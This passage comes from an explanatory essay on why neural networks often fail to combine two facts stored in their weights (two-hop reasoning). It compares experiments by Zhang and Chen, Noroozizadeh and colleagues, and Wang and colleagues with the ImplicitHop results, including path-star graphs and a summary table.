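where q(v) is the probability of token v and W(v) is its embedding. If the network gives Ben a probability of 0.95 and Dan 0.05, the second pass receives 95 per cent of Ben's embedding plus 5 per cent of Dan's. This is almost what it would receive if somebody had typed "Ben". When trained only on answers, two of the three Baton variants answered nearly every question about the unpractised set.

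To check that the embedding was responsible, Zhang and Chen passed on the network's raw internal activity instead. Final accuracy fell from 99 to 2 per cent, although the network still had the right bridge for at least 99.9 per cent of the questions. So a network can have the correct intermediate result and still fail because the next step can't use it in that form. Similarly, kernel models with a perfect code for the parts can't always turn it into the right answer.

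Results were worse when the networks were trained on every word, and one of the two variants that had succeeded scored close to zero. In that variant, the network has to form the bridge at the same point where it must predict the next word. After "Ada's landlord's", the next word is a relation such as "employer", so training pushes the network to represent "employer" there instead of "Ben". When Zhang and Chen stopped training it on that one word, its accuracy peaked at 93 per cent on average but fell to 6 per cent by the end.

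The other variant computes the bridge in a separate stream that doesn't have to predict anything. Its accuracy peaked at 78 per cent on average and then fell to 49 per cent. During the decline it still recalled every fact and usually found the right bridge, so the second lookup must have deteriorated. In a related experiment, Zhang and Chen replaced the uncertain next words with fixed probabilities. Accuracy still declined, but it stayed at 99 to 100 per cent when the network learned only the answers of two-hop sentences and not their other words. They don't know how learning those other words damages the lookup.

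These small networks read sentences of a single form, so large language models may not fail for the same reasons. But the results suggest an explanation for the middling scores in *ImplicitHop*. Ordinary text often uses facts about famous people and places as the second part of a combination, and models may have a usable copy of some of these facts but not of others. When Claude goes from Dallas through Texas to Austin, the second fact is a state's capital, which is the kind of fact we would expect it to be able to use there. Researchers could test this explanation on a model with public training data by counting how often each fact appears as the second part of a combination.

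### Why networks can find paths they never practised

The path-star networks seem to contradict all this. They chose the right first step along arms of up to ten links, using only links stored in their weights. Noroozizadeh and colleagues suggest that this supports the case for knowledge in the weights over knowledge in the prompt, while *ImplicitHop* reports much better results with facts in the prompt. The results fit together once we separate tasks with one kind of link from tasks with named relations:

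| | Facts in the prompt | Facts in the weights |
|---|---|---|
| One kind of link | Path-star training fails even on tiny graphs; 9–40% at two links in *ImplicitHop*'s random graphs | Up to 100% on unseen path-star arms |
| Named relations | At least 94% with up to three facts in *ImplicitHop* | 37–64% with two facts in *ImplicitHop*; 0% for isolated facts in Wang and colleagues' network |

A model can use a named relation to find the next statement it needs when the facts are in the prompt. If the facts are stored in the weights and the same kind of link repeats, a network can skip the chain of lookups by arranging the nodes in a map and comparing how close they are.

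Closeness is of little use for answering two-hop questions in Wang and colleagues' graph. Each entity has 20 relations, each leading to an entity with 20 more, so 400 two-hop questions start from each entity. Their answers are spread over about 360 of the 2,000 entities, so a network that encoded only which entities were two links away would still have hundreds of candidates. The graph also has little overall shape, since nearly every entity is within three links of every other. In contrast, a path-star graph has long arms that meet only at the root, which makes it easy to tell which nodes belong together.

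The path-star networks had also been trained on the kind of question they were tested on, using most arms of the same graph. The remaining arms resemble isolated facts, because none of their links appeared in a path example. But the network doesn't need a second copy of those links, because training on single links had already placed the nodes on the map, and training on paths along the other arms taught it to use the map. The models in *ImplicitHop* presumably had much less training on two-hop questions answered in a single step. In Zhang and Chen's experiment, the training and test questions shared relations but no entities.

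The path-star task also requires less precision. Noroozizadeh and colleagues describe retrieval from a lookup table as precise and from a map as approximate. An approximate position is enough to choose between arms that are far apart, even if there are 10,000 of them. If the question is what year the director of *Jaws* was born, an approximate position might lead to the 1940s, but only 1946 is correct.

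Wang and colleagues' comparison task shows the same advantage without a path. In a harder version, they withheld some entities' values from the network and gave it only comparisons between these entities and others. The network had to combine several facts to compare two entities with unknown values, and it was right 99.3 per cent of the time. Its internal activity contained most of the missing values. It had evidently placed each entity on a scale, and the question required only the order of two positions.

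A network can sometimes combine facts in its weights even when the relations are named. Nishi and colleagues' network did so by adding distances around a ring, but "director" and "birth year" don't correspond to regular movements like these. To answer the question about *Jaws*, a model has to find Spielberg and then look up a fact about him, which must be stored where the second lookup can reach it.
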